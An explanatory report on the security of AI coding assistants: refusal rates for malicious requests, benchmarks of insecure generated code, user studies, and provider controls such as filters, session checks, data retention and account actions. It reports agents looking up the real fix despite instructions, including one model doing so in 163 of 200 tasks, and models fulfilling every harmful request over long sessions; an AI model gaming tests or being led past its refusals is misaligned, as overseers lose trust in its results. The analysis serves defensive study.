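Results for recent coding agents vary widely. In a July 2026 study, four models in GitHub Copilot fulfilled 8 of 816 harmful requests in direct chat, but all 816 over a longer coding session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports much more favourable results for its models' handling of malicious requests in Claude Code.

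Anthropic tested models on 61 requests that violate its policies, such as writing malware or covert monitoring software, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. The models had Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt and received each request ten times. A separate test used 112 harmful tasks in which the model operated a computer through a graphical interface or a command line.

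| Model | Malicious requests refused in Claude Code | Permitted requests fulfilled in Claude Code | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

These models refuse most openly malicious requests even with tools available, while helping with nearly all of the permitted security work. Trained refusal evidently can largely carry over to a coding agent. The remaining failures still matter, because at a refusal rate of 90.3% the model failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 runs, and someone seeking malware can try again after a refusal.

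Small differences in the table mean little. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 are about two runs apart on malicious requests. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.1 by about 41 runs, but the ten runs of each request are not independent. If Opus 5 handled just four of the 61 requests differently from Mythos 5.1 in all ten runs, that would account for nearly all of the gap.

Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in Claude Code but the highest for harmful tasks in the computer-use test. The two tests contain different tasks, so the setting may not explain the difference. Even so, a model's refusal rate in one kind of agent is not a general measure of its safety. The Claude Code test also uses individual requests, so it reveals little about harm that becomes apparent only over a long exchange.

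Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. A Fable user would therefore probably succeed with fewer malicious requests than the table suggests, but the classifiers might also block some of the user's legitimate work. The table doesn't measure either effect. For ordinary chat, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

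According to notes on Anthropic's April system card, published under the title *Claude Code*, Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests without a reminder connected with its file tool, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% with the reminder. Both the model and the safeguard differ, so comparing these figures can't show whether the reminder helped.

Newer models have not improved steadily. Sonnet 5's 90.7% is well above the earlier figure for Sonnet 4.6, but Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are below Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since updated the evaluation, so comparisons across system cards are rough. But Anthropic also reported in the Mythos 5 card that the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, which supports the same conclusion.

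The September results describe an older generation of models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on November 9, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 is open to all users, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research, so access depends partly on account checks.

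## Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests

A model has no reason to refuse a request for ordinary software, so whether the code is secure usually depends on how the model chooses to write it. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gives the example of a database query in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*. A developer can ask for a query without specifying how the program should build it. A prepared statement is safe because it keeps the user's input separate from the database command. Joining the two into a single string is unsafe because an attacker can type in commands of their own. Both versions return the right records in an ordinary test, so the developer may never notice the difference.

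### A weak hash that fits the file

Suppose a developer is adding a login check to a file that already stores passwords:

```python
def register(email, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db.save(email, digest)

def check_login(email, password):
    
```

The cursor is on the last line. A completion model might well continue with

```python
digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
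return digest == db.load(email)
```

The program now works, but it is insecure. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a password into a string of fixed length so that the database doesn't have to hold the password itself. MD5 is very fast, so someone who steals the database can test billions of guesses against it. Functions designed for passwords, such as Argon2, are deliberately slow and add a random value for each user.

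The weak line fits this file better than a strong one would. If the model used Argon2 in `check_login` alone, nobody could log in, because its output wouldn't match the MD5 hashes in the database. A proper fix changes both functions and replaces each user's old hash when they next log in, which a model that only inserts code at the cursor can't do.

A chat assistant could supply the matching line and warn the developer about MD5, and a coding agent could make the whole repair, though neither is certain to do so. An inline model that can return only edits has no good place for the warning. The kind of tool can therefore matter for insecure code, even though refusal is not the issue.

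The example illustrates a mechanism but isn't a typical failure. Current models pass about 87% of Veracode's tasks on weak cryptography, according to Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). There is better evidence that the surrounding code affects what a model writes. OpenAI's researchers found in 2021 that Codex wrote worse code after subtly buggy examples, and a much newer study shows that surrounding code can also improve the output.

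*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models by having them complete short functions in five programming languages. Some of the functions had to check the signature on a token, a piece of data that a program uses to confirm who a user is. The check is only safe if the program also requires a particular signing algorithm. Among the samples that worked, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The same models wrote all of them, but the Python library only decodes a token if the program names an algorithm. Python code therefore needed the secure line in order to work, and almost every Python sample included it.

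Ong and Vikati (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*. They had both agents build the same web application, left the security defaults open, and ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. They think the headline scores mostly reflect the framework, the ready-made code the application was built on.

### Early tests of Copilot

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios based on the US non-profit MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. According to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), a later replication by Majdinasab and colleagues found a rate of around 27%. The lower rate suggests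 progress only to the extent that the two studies used the same languages and scenarios.

Both figures come from scenarios where a flaw was easy to introduce, so they don't measure how often Copilot writes vulnerable code in everyday work. Fu and colleagues came closer to measuring that by examining AI-generated snippets in public GitHub projects. They found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Developers had already accepted and published this code, so any checking they did had not removed the flaws.

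*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* raises a different objection, that early prompts often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the results. This is a fair criticism of tests meant to measure what a model writes from scratch, but inline completion tools rarely work from scratch, and real files contain flawed code too. For these tools, the results would be too high only if the test files were worse than the files developers actually work on, and the early studies don't show whether they were.

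Few studies compare AI coding tools with human developers. Asare and colleagues did so by having Copilot write code in situations where developers had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the corrected one, but less consistently than a human developer would. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of AI code security typically have no matched human-written code, so a 40% rate of insecure code can't show by itself that the tool is worse than its users.

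The measured rate of insecure code can depend more on how researchers check the code than on which model wrote it. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that CodeQL, an automated scanner, found the target weakness in 18.46% of one set of Copilot samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. Scanners miss insecure code that matches none of their rules. Newer benchmarks therefore often run the code and attack it. This shows whether a weakness is real, but it covers only the attacks the researchers thought to include.

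### What happens when people use the tools

A developer can correct or reject an insecure suggestion, so tests of a model by itself may overstate the harm. Three user studies of code written with an assistant had conflicting results. Perry and colleagues found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. According to *Decalage* (2026), Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant raised the rate of critical bugs by no more than 10%. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) found more secure solutions with Copilot on the harder of two problems.

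| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 students and professionals | 58 students | 25, of whom 23 were students |
| Tool | Codex | An earlier Codex model | GitHub Copilot |
| Task | Six short problems in Python, JavaScript and C | A shopping list program in C, split into 12 functions | Two problems in C |
| Time | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
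| Security with the tool | Worse | Slightly worse at most | No significant difference |

The third result is weaker than it sounds. Every participant solved one problem with Copilot and one without, and two people checked each solution for a list of possible weaknesses, 11 for the easier problem and 12 for the harder one. The score was

score = 100 × (1 − weaknesses found / weaknesses possible)

On the harder problem, working solutions averaged 5.2 weaknesses with Copilot and 6.0 without, in groups of only ten and eight people. On the easier problem, the averages were 2.5 with Copilot and 2.1 without. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.36 and 0.44, respectively), so the results are compatible with Copilot slightly improving security, slightly worsening it or making no difference.

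Asare and colleagues suggest that people who are struggling may stop worrying about security and accept anything that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay about as secure as before. If so, Copilot would help most when its user is under pressure and could hurt a careful user. The idea is plausible but needs a larger study.

The studies' results may also differ because of the tasks they used. Perry and colleagues asked participants to write code for tasks such as encryption and message signing, where security depends on choosing the right method, and people may accept the assistant's choice. Sandoval and colleagues had participants write a shopping list program in C, where the likely flaws were memory errors, which people often make without an assistant. All three studies used models that are now several years old, and none tested a coding agent.

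Participants in the Copilot study accepted about 84% of its suggestions and edited about a fifth of those they accepted, even though the researchers had told them to write secure code. Most were using Copilot for the first time, and experienced users may be more selective. Still, the high acceptance rate is a reason not to rely too heavily on developers' approval as a safeguard.

### Newer models write better code and somewhat safer code

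The study of 32 models by Santos de Moura and colleagues shows change over time most clearly, because it runs the same tests on successive models from seven families. Each model receives part of a file, including a function's first line and a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. The model then writes the rest. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another attacks it.

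With 119 functions and 100 attempts at each, the models wrote 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest model produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one did. None of them closed the gap between the two. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% of all attempts worked but were insecure. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure was 28%, and since 94% of its attempts worked,

insecure share of working code = 0.28 / 0.94 ≈ 30%

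Newer models also brought back some old flaws. In one task, earlier models wrote code that searched for the user's term as plain text. Several of the newest models wrote code that treats the term as a regular expression, which makes the search more capable but lets an attacker enter a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computing time to process. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 kinds of weakness that the models handled worst.

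Veracode's figures show a similar split between kinds of flaw. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks in which models complete a function from a comment, with no security instruction, and the company runs its own scanner on the results. In October 2026 the average pass rate was 62%, up from 56% in the summer, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared the lead at 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although Veracode (2026) calls it a record and gives the previous high as 68%.

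The rise in the average may be partly an illusion too. Vonk noticed that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the gain could come from stronger models joining the list. The averages by type of flaw barely moved:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

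The mean of these four averages is about 50%, well below 62%. The company may weight the tasks differently, but Vonk found no explanation in its blog post. The figures are good evidence that models handle some flaws far better than others, but they don't give much support to the claim of a six-point improvement.

Log injection is a particularly persistent problem. If a program logs the username from every failed login, an attacker can add a false entry to the log by putting a line break in the username. Veracode attributes the low scores to models having to trace user input through the whole application. That can't be the full explanation, because nearly all the working samples in the 32-model study had the same flaw, even though the message went straight into the log within a single function. Perhaps models leave the line breaks in because most of the code they learned from does too.

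Completion tools often use models trained specifically for programming, but that training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Coding models average 51% on Veracode's tasks and general-purpose ones 52%, according to *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*. In the 32-model study, one coding model, Qwen 3 Coder, was clearly less secure on six kinds of weakness than the general models before and after it.

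### Knowing the defence and leaving it out

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, found a wider gap. Kabanov tested two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 coding tasks from two existing benchmarks. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. The security company Checkmarx, which has an interest in the conclusion that AI code needs checking, initiated and paid for the study, but Kabanov kept control of the design and analysis.

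Published accounts disagree about what the main security figure, 24% to 36%, means. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* describes it as the share of working code that is secure, while Lagonsin's *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (2026) describes it as the share of all answers that both worked and avoided the flaw. If Checkmarx is right, 64% to 76% of the working code had the flaw, which fits Lagonsin's own statement that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of it did. If Lagonsin's description is right, the secure share of working code could be as high as 36 / 83 = 43%, so less than half of the working code was secure on either reading.

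The models could often name the right defence when asked, and in several cases a model described it in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report the same gap between what models know and the code they write in their tests of models and coding agents, although models with a better understanding of secure coding principles tended to write more secure code.

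This may be why simply asking for secure code helps so little. On tasks set in real projects, an instruction to follow security best practice raised Kabanov's results by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Asking for more reasoning didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model list possible threats before writing code helped more, raising the share of solutions that were both secure and working to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. These extra steps use four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, which is feasible for a chat assistant or an agent but not for an inline tool that has to respond in a fraction of a second.

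### Agents in real projects

Completing one function is much easier than building a program. In BaxBench, models write the complete server side of a web application, and attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that on SecureVibeBench, which tests coding agents on tasks from real projects, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

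SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that Kabanov also used, has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real vulnerability that the developers later fixed. The researchers removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description. The agent could use tests that checked whether the feature worked, but it could not see the security tests. In the original study, the best combination of agent and model produced working code in 61% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 10.5%.

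The security company Endor Labs has repeated the benchmark with commercial agents. One row of its results, in Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, covers OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4, which had the highest security score. Its code worked in 62.6% of tasks and was both working and secure in 17.3%, so

secure share of working code = 17.3 / 62.6 ≈ 28%

Compagna writes that about 83% of the code from today's best agents contains vulnerabilities. That figure appears to be 100 minus 17.3, which counts every failed solution as vulnerable. Of the code that works, and that someone might therefore use, 72% contains vulnerabilities.

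Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor wrote working code most often, in 84.4% of tasks, but its code was also secure in only 7.8% of tasks, or about 9% of the working solutions. Part of the difference between agents may come from which tasks each one solved, since an agent that solves more of the difficult tasks may have more chances to introduce a flaw. Within days, Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* reported that a newer model had improved on these results.

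SusVibes is deliberately difficult because it includes only features that human developers had got wrong at least once. Its scores therefore reflect how agents perform where mistakes are likely, and the share of flawed code across a whole project should be lower.

Some agents also cheated by looking up the real fix, which was still in each project's history, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 4.6, running in an agent called SWE-Agent, did so in 163 of the 200 tasks. Endor Labs checks for this and leaves the affected results out of its scores. Neither Checkmarx nor Lagonsin mentions a similar correction in Kabanov's study. If it made none, that could be one reason for its higher security figures, along with its newer models and different mix of tasks.

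### The same model in different tools

None of these studies tests one model on the same tasks as a chat assistant, an inline completion tool and an agent, so they can't show how much the kind of tool matters. They offer partial comparisons.

CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023 and Kabanov later reran, was designed for this kind of comparison. It builds two kinds of test from insecure lines found in open-source projects. In the autocomplete test, the model receives the code that preceded the insecure line and continues it. In the instruction test, it receives a written request for the same code. The two tests give the same model the same underlying task and differ only in the form of the prompt.

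Even so, a difference between the two scores would be hard to interpret. The autocomplete prompt includes code from a file where somebody made the mistake, and the written request omits most of that context. If autocomplete had a higher rate of flaws, the cause could be the flawed surrounding code, as in the MD5 example, rather than completion itself. Both tests also send prompts straight to a model, without an editor or a product's filters. The benchmark's detector finds only 79% of the flaws that people identify, and neither published account of Kabanov's rerun separates the two kinds of prompt.

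The Endor Labs results allow a comparison between agents, because four models ran in two different ones:

| Model | Agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cursor | 31.8% | 7.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Code | 41.9% | 8.4% | 20% |
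| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 19.6% | 5.0% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Agent | 20.7% | 4.5% | 22% |

For two of the models, changing the agent moved the share of working code by ten points, but the secure share of that code never moved by more than about four. The choice of agent seems to affect whether the code works more than whether working code is secure. But a score of 7.8% is only about 16 tasks out of 200, so a moderate effect on security could easily go unnoticed. All the tools in the table are agents, so it has no data on chat or inline completion.

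Scores from different benchmarks don't show whether a model writes less secure code when it works as an agent. In the 32-model study, about 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working code was secure when it completed single functions. On SusVibes, where it worked as an agent in Cursor, the figure was about 18% (13.4 / 73.7). The tasks alone could explain the whole difference, because the first test uses short, self-contained functions and the second uses features that human developers had already got wrong. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of how the model is used, researchers would have to give one model the same unfinished function in the same project as a question, as a gap at the cursor and as an agent's task, then run the same attacks on all three results.

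## Controls a provider can apply to models, filters and accounts

A provider can apply controls when it trains a model, checks a response, inspects a file an agent has written, reviews a session or decides what an account may do. The later stages provide more evidence, but controls there usually require the provider to read or keep more of a customer's code.

### Training the model to suggest nothing

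A provider could train its inline completion model to return an empty response when the code looks harmful. The model would judge whatever is in its prompt, typically the current file and recent edits. This adds no delay and doesn't require the provider to store anything. Aligned models complied much less often in Zhang and colleagues' completion tests, which gives some reason to expect this training to work.

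Overly broad safety training hinders developers whose legitimate work resembles something harmful. If training made Copilot's current model wrongly withhold one in every thousand suggestions, its share of empty responses on Microsoft's benchmark would rise only from 47.1% to about 47.15%. That change would be too small to notice in the product's statistics, but a developer of security tools might lose many suggestions. The provider could test for this with pairs of files that differ only in purpose, checking whether the model returns nothing for the harmful file and still helps with the harmless one.

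Empty responses suit inline completion better than chat assistants or agents. A chat assistant can explain why it won't help, and an agent that silently skips part of a task could leave a project broken.

Training is also slow to change. If people find a new way to misuse a tool, the provider has to train and test another version of the model, whereas it can update a separate filter without retraining the model.

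### Filtering each response

A filter on the model's output can work with any of the three tools, although inline completion leaves very little time to run it. The filter doesn't need to store the code after checking it. Organisations can exclude chosen files from Copilot's prompts, which protects sensitive code but gives a filter less context.

The rarity of malicious code is probably a bigger problem than the delay. Take a hypothetical tool that makes 1,000,000 suggestions, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious suggestions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore catches 9 malicious suggestions and flags about 1,000 legitimate ones, so

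share of alarms that are right = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More generally, let *p* be the share of suggestions that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate suggestions that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching all 10 malicious suggestions would barely help, because only about 1% of alarms would then be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter would have to cut its false alarms roughly 110-fold, to at most about 0.0009% of legitimate suggestions.

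A filter with the same error rates would work very well against insecure code, because insecure code is far more common than malware. If 5% of the million suggestions contained a security flaw, the filter would catch 45,000 of the flawed suggestions and wrongly flag 950 sound ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be right. Real scanners may be much less accurate, but a provider can expect more useful alarms from a filter for common flaws than from one for malware.

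GitHub's filters for insecure code either block the suggestion or notify the developer, according to an older GitHub FAQ. A notification makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the developer can read the warning and keep the code. It would not prevent misuse, because someone who wants malware already knows what the code is for.

The harm from a 1% success rate depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If the filter only hides the suggestion, losing 1,000 legitimate suggestions in a million may be acceptable, since developers can write those lines themselves. It is less acceptable if most of the losses fall on a few people, as they did when Copilot stopped working in files about gender. Suspending an account after a single alarm would be much worse, because the provider could punish more than a hundred innocent users for every guilty one.

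Paying people to review the alarms would also be expensive. According to Cheney's account, Copilot receives 400 million completion requests a day. If every request produced a suggestion, the hypothetical filter would raise about 400,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 800 people working eight-hour days.

A slower second filter could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it examines only the 1,009 flagged suggestions, catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Even if this check took two seconds, it would add only about two milliseconds per suggestion on average, because so few suggestions would need it. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the two filters' mistakes as unrelated, when the same unusual but legitimate code may well trigger both.

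### Inspecting the files an agent writes

A filter for agents has to check files and tool calls as well as the agent's final message, which may leave out what the agent put in a file. When a model writes a file directly, a filter on the provider's servers can read the contents in the tool call before the harness executes the call. The filter can often check a whole function or file at once, and it has more time than a filter for inline completions. If an agent writes 30 files during a ten-minute task, a one-second check on each adds half a minute.

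This check can still miss files that an agent downloads or generates by running a command on the developer's machine, because their contents may never return to the model. A provider that hosts the agent's working environment, as GitHub does for its cloud agent, could examine the finished files as well as the tool calls. But those files may contain customer records or company secrets unrelated to the task, so thorough inspection intrudes more on privacy.

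A provider also has to connect its filters to each new product. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, Microsoft, 2025) reports that in November 2025, Copilot's check for matches with public code did not apply to its coding agent. Safeguards under the same brand may therefore cover one tool and not another. Independent testing has a similar gap, since the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis covers offensive cybersecurity but leaves malicious tool calls for a future version.

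### Judging a whole session

A few weak signals can be convincing when they come from the same session. Suppose the hypothetical million suggestions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 suggestions each, and all 10 malicious suggestions belong to one session. The provider now raises an alarm only when a session collects a certain number of flags. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

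| Flags needed for an alarm | Legitimate sessions wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 950 | 0.1% |
| 2 | About 46 | 2% |
| 3 | About 1.5 | 40% |
| 4 | About 0.04 | 96% |

The malicious session is almost certain to reach four flags, because the filter catches nine of its ten malicious suggestions on average. A legitimate session reaches four flags by chance only about once per 28 million suggestions. The provider gets this improvement by counting flags, without needing a better filter.

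Counting flags works best when misuse is concentrated in a few sessions and the filter's mistakes are spread across many. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so a developer who tests websites for vulnerabilities could trigger four false alarms in one morning. The advantage also disappears if the ten malicious suggestions come from ten different sessions.

A session can also reveal a purpose that no single response shows. Code that encrypts every file in a folder might be part of a backup program, but that is very unlikely if a ransom note appears later in the same session.

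Session checks seem especially important for coding agents because, in the July 2026 study, Copilot's models rarely fulfilled harmful requests in direct chat but always did over a longer session. A provider that judged each message separately could easily miss their combined purpose.

An agent's prompt usually contains much of the session, so the provider can check the session as it happens without storing it afterwards. The provider can do the same with a chat conversation. An inline completion prompt contains only recent edits and some code, so to check a whole session the provider would have to keep earlier prompts or at least a running count of flags. A count reveals much less about a customer's code than the prompts do, but a reviewer couldn't use it to tell whether the flags were mistakes.

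Session checks can run in the background to avoid slowing the tool down, but a developer may accept the code, or an agent may run it, before the check finishes. A provider could make an agent wait for approval before riskier actions and check everything else in the background.

Some misuse becomes visible only across several sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to get a request past a safeguard. To find such patterns, the provider has to keep a record of earlier requests.

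### What GitHub and Anthropic keep

GitHub keeps the least data about inline completion, which also gives a filter the least information. For business and enterprise customers, Copilot doesn't retain prompts or suggestions from inline completion or from chat in the editor, according to jorgebalderas. Microsoft's contract terms, *GitHub Offerings*, also commit GitHub to deleting these prompts once it has generated the suggestions. The terms make exceptions for tools outside the editor, such as the command line, and for some custom settings.

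GitHub keeps more data when people use Copilot outside a code editor. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that chat on its website and mobile app would move to the system behind its cloud agent no earlier than September 28. After the move, GitHub would keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days.

Anthropic's rules depend more on the model. *Covered Models* lists the models whose abilities Anthropic considers risky enough to need extra safeguards, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. By default, Anthropic requires prompts to these models and their outputs to be available for at least 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service.

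| Product and use | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business or Enterprise, inline completion and chat in the editor | No prompts or suggestions | Not applicable |
| Copilot chat on GitHub's website and mobile app | Prompts and responses | 28 days, changing to the life of the account |
| Copilot cloud agent | Session logs | Life of the account |
| Claude chat and Claude Code, with a Fable or Mythos model | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default |
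| Claude Code with another model, in an organisation with zero data retention | No prompts or outputs | Not applicable |

The two companies also keep data for different reasons. According to GitHub's older FAQ, chat on its website, on mobile and at the command line needs the conversation history to give good answers. Anthropic keeps data from its strongest models specifically to look for misuse. A provider may keep data for a long time without monitoring it, so the table shows only what a provider could review, not how carefully it does so.

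GitHub collects engagement data on inline completion, recording events such as accepted and dismissed suggestions under a pseudonymous identifier. It keeps this data for two years, according to jorgebalderas. The data could show that an account had accepted an unusual number of suggestions, but probably not what the code did.

For individual accounts, by contrast, GitHub may use prompts, suggestions and code snippets to train AI models from April 24, 2026, unless the user opts out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub must therefore be able to store at least some of this material. But the material is a poor basis for finding misuse, because users can opt out and the stated purpose of collecting it is training.

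Anthropic's retention rule also applies inside Copilot. When Copilot users choose Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs so that its classifiers can check them for harmful use, as GitHub (2026) explained when it added the model in September. At that time, all Claude models in Copilot except Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had zero data retention. Whether Anthropic keeps a developer's data can therefore depend on the model they choose, even within the same agent and editor. The rule probably doesn't affect inline suggestions, because GitHub uses its own specialised models for those.

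Organisations have to decide whether to accept the extra monitoring. GitHub leaves Fable 5.1 off by default for business and enterprise customers, and administrators agree to data retention when they turn it on. A company that can't agree to retention can still use other Claude models without it, so strict monitoring of the strongest model may lead some legitimate customers to choose a less capable one.

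Anthropic tries to limit the loss of privacy. Automated systems scan the stored data, and staff can't read it by default. If a system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Some organisations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention. In Copilot, this exemption lasts until the end of 2026. Anthropic is replacing it with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Under the exemption, Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and can act against an account, but slow patterns of misuse are harder to find.

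### Acting on an account

Account controls suit all three kinds of tool because they don't depend on what a response looks like. The provider can slow an account down, withdraw a particular model, ask for proof of identity or suspend the user. These measures add no delay to an ordinary suggestion. They can intrude heavily on privacy, since the provider may have to connect a person's identity with weeks of code and conversation.

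An account's history, like a session's, can help the provider distinguish real misuse from false alarms. A single flag on an account with three years of ordinary use is probably a mistake, but flags on several days deserve a closer look. The provider can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might hide a suggestion after one flag and have a person review the account after ten, before anyone decides to suspend it.

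Suspending an account is less effective if the user can open another. In September 2026, GitHub began to strengthen its vetting of new business and enterprise customers who pay by credit card or PayPal, and it now requires payment for each new user before granting access to Copilot. GitHub gave availability and reliability as its reasons, not misuse, but the change should still make it somewhat more expensive to return after losing an account.

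Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on misuse they have found. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, cites the company's September 2026 threat intelligence report for the risk that people will use AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Such reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens and help other companies look for it, but they can't establish what share of misuse a provider catches, because nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. A rise in account suspensions could mean more misuse or better detection.

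With verified access, a provider uses account information to loosen restrictions for some users. For example, a security company that Anthropic has approved to use Mythos can do work that Fable's filters might block. This is close to Campbell's suggestion, because the provider checks the organisation instead of relying on a claim in the prompt.

Verification also changes the base rate of misuse. If misuse is ten times rarer among approved security companies than among other users, an even larger share of a filter's alarms about them will be false, so it makes sense to block less of their work. But an employee could still misuse an approved account, or an outsider could steal it. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also applies to Mythos, and the temporary exemption from that rule covers only Fable. Approved partners therefore face fewer restrictions on what they can ask but have less opportunity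 to avoid a later review.

Verified access fits chat assistants and coding agents best, because they can use a different model or set of filters for each customer. An inline tool could do the same, but knowing a user's professional status helps less in judging a single line of code than in judging an openly stated request to analyse malware. Verification also takes time and could exclude independent researchers and small open-source projects that have no company to vouch for them.

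### Holding back a model until its filters improve

A provider can also delay a model's release if it decides that its filters aren't good enough. Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which the company had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

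News reports differ on whether this pause on releases and another delay were one decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, separates them, reporting that the delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining the next model and that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. The pause on releases depends on the filters and has no such timetable.

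The pause is good evidence that Anthropic does not consider trained refusal sufficient for its most capable models. It is weaker evidence about how well the company's filters perform, because Amodei did not say, when he explained it, whether they missed too much misuse or blocked too much legitimate work. If the filters missed too much, Anthropic may need to make them more sensitive, which would probably increase false alarms. If they blocked too much, it may need more accurate filters or better information about sessions and accounts.

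Holding back a model protects users of every tool that would have included it, but it also delays legitimate work. It doesn't affect models that people already have. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, so a provider can limit use before any customer has access.

### Models on the user's own machine

All of these controls except training require a provider between the user and the model. If someone downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and runs it on their own computer, no company checks the prompt or response or keeps a session history, and there is no account to suspend. The user can add a filter, but someone who wants malware has no reason to add one.

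A provider can still apply controls to an open-weight model when people use it through the provider's service. GitHub offers open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K2.7 through Copilot but leaves them off by default for organisations, according to its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). GitHub can filter requests to these models and control who has access through Copilot, but it can't do so when someone runs the same model at home.

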